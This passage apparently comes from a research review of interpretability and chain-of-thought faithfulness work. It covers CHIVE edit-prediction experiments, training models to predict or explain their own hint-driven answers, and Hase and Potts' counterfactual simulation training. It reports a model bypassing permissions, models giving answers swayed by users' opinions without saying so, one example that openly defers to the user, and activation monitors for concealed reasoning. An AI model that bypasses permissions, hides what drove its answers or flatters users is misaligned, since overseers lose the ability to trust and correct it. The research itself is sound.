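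Anthropic uses tools like these in the safety reports it publishes with its models, so the result also affects how much weight to give those reports. One report concluded that a model that bypassed permissions saw this as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions when it did not see bypassing them as legitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" and reporting what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

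Anthropic's interpretability team has become more interested in such tools, partly because written reasoning may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The CHIVE result doesn't count against such monitors, because a monitor that notices signs of concealment can be useful even if it can't tell what would have prevented the concealment. But the team also investigates past incidents, and Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on identifying which factors in the context drove a model's decision, which is much closer to the question that the three tools didn't help answer.

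### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 claims, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its improvement didn't depend on a stronger model's experiments.

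They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training hadn't covered. Some hints were users' own opinions on whether someone in a story had behaved badly. Others came with exam questions, such as a professor's supposed answer. In every case, the model had followed the hint and had to say whether it would have answered differently without it. The table shows how often it said yes, alongside Opus 4.8's predictions from the same transcripts.

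| Predictor | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, predicting Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, predicting Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

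Before training, the small model answered yes in almost every case, while the large model rarely did. Training helped both models tell the cases apart, but the large one still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer.

Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Their scores came within 0.03 of Opus's on every set. When Karvonen and colleagues restored the claims they had filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, mainly on behaviours with vague causes.

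This improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse was also true. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had found that models' own explanations were slightly more useful than other models', and an earlier study of planted hints found an advantage for self-prediction in this same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs, but suggest that a model may first have to learn its general habits from the data, and that 24,000 examples may not have been enough to get past that stage because the behaviours were so varied.

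Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B for departing from its original responses in ordinary conversation. The penalty kept its behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve the predictions. A developer could therefore add this kind of training to a finished model with little effect on how it responds to users.

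### Training a model to explain itself

A yes/no predictor helps only people who already know which edit to ask about. So Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations that list the causes of a behaviour and the experiments supporting them.

This worked less well. On the planted hints, the large model's accuracy in saying whether the hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The small model learned to attribute its answers to the hint, but did so about as often when the hint hadn't mattered as when it had. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had influenced its answer and 82% of those where it hadn't.

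On new CHIVE investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but made strong observers' predictions worse. The strong observers could already predict the effects fairly well from the transcript, and the explanations confidently described specific edits that often wouldn't have worked. An overseer who tested such explanations only on a weak observer might wrongly conclude that the explanations were safe to rely on.

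These results seem to conflict with those of Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who found that explanations from all 18 models they tested helped observers, without any special training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Mayne, Kang and colleagues used structured cases such as patient records, where an explanation that names an important symptom also helps with predictions about the next patient. CHIVE is designed to find behaviour that a capable model fails to predict, so general knowledge is less useful. Its transcripts are also long, and an explanation can identify one real cause without helping anyone predict the effect of a different edit. Both findings can be right, but the less favourable one is more relevant to someone investigating a strange failure.

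### Rewarding reasoning that makes answers predictable

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the simplest version of their method, the model answers a question with a planted hint and the same question without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the first model's answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the first model more likely to write the reasoning that led to a correct prediction and less likely to write the reasoning that led to a wrong one.

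The training is meant to reveal the influence of hints, not remove it. In one example, a woman asked whether she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband had been saving, and the prompt included a hint that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answered no, but readers could now tell that the answer depended on the hint.

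Hase and Potts scored how well the simulator detected the influence of hints with

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A simulator that detected 64% of influenced answers and raised no false alarms would score √(0.64 × 1) = 80%. One that never reported influence would score zero, even if hints rarely mattered. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's scores by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On a test of logical inference, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Telling models to explain themselves more fully, or giving them more time to reason, worked much less well.

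Hase and Potts also tested related questions that contained no hints and were written by a language model. For example, one might ask for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. On these questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came because the model's answers became easier to predict without the reasoning.

Planted hints are unusually easy to explain, because one sentence admitting the hint's influence is enough. For a general question, the reasoning has to include a principle that also settles the next case. Even among hints, the training helped much less with some kinds than others. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as those marking it as incorrect. If the model had learned to report whatever influenced it, the direction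 of the hint should have mattered much less.

Hase and Potts trained models separately on hints and on general questions, and saw no transfer from one to the other. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on yes/no questions, and the training carried over to hints it had not covered. But yes/no questions are easier because the possible cause is already in the question. Their models did worse when they had to identify the cause themselves, as a user would need them to do when asking why a model did something strange.
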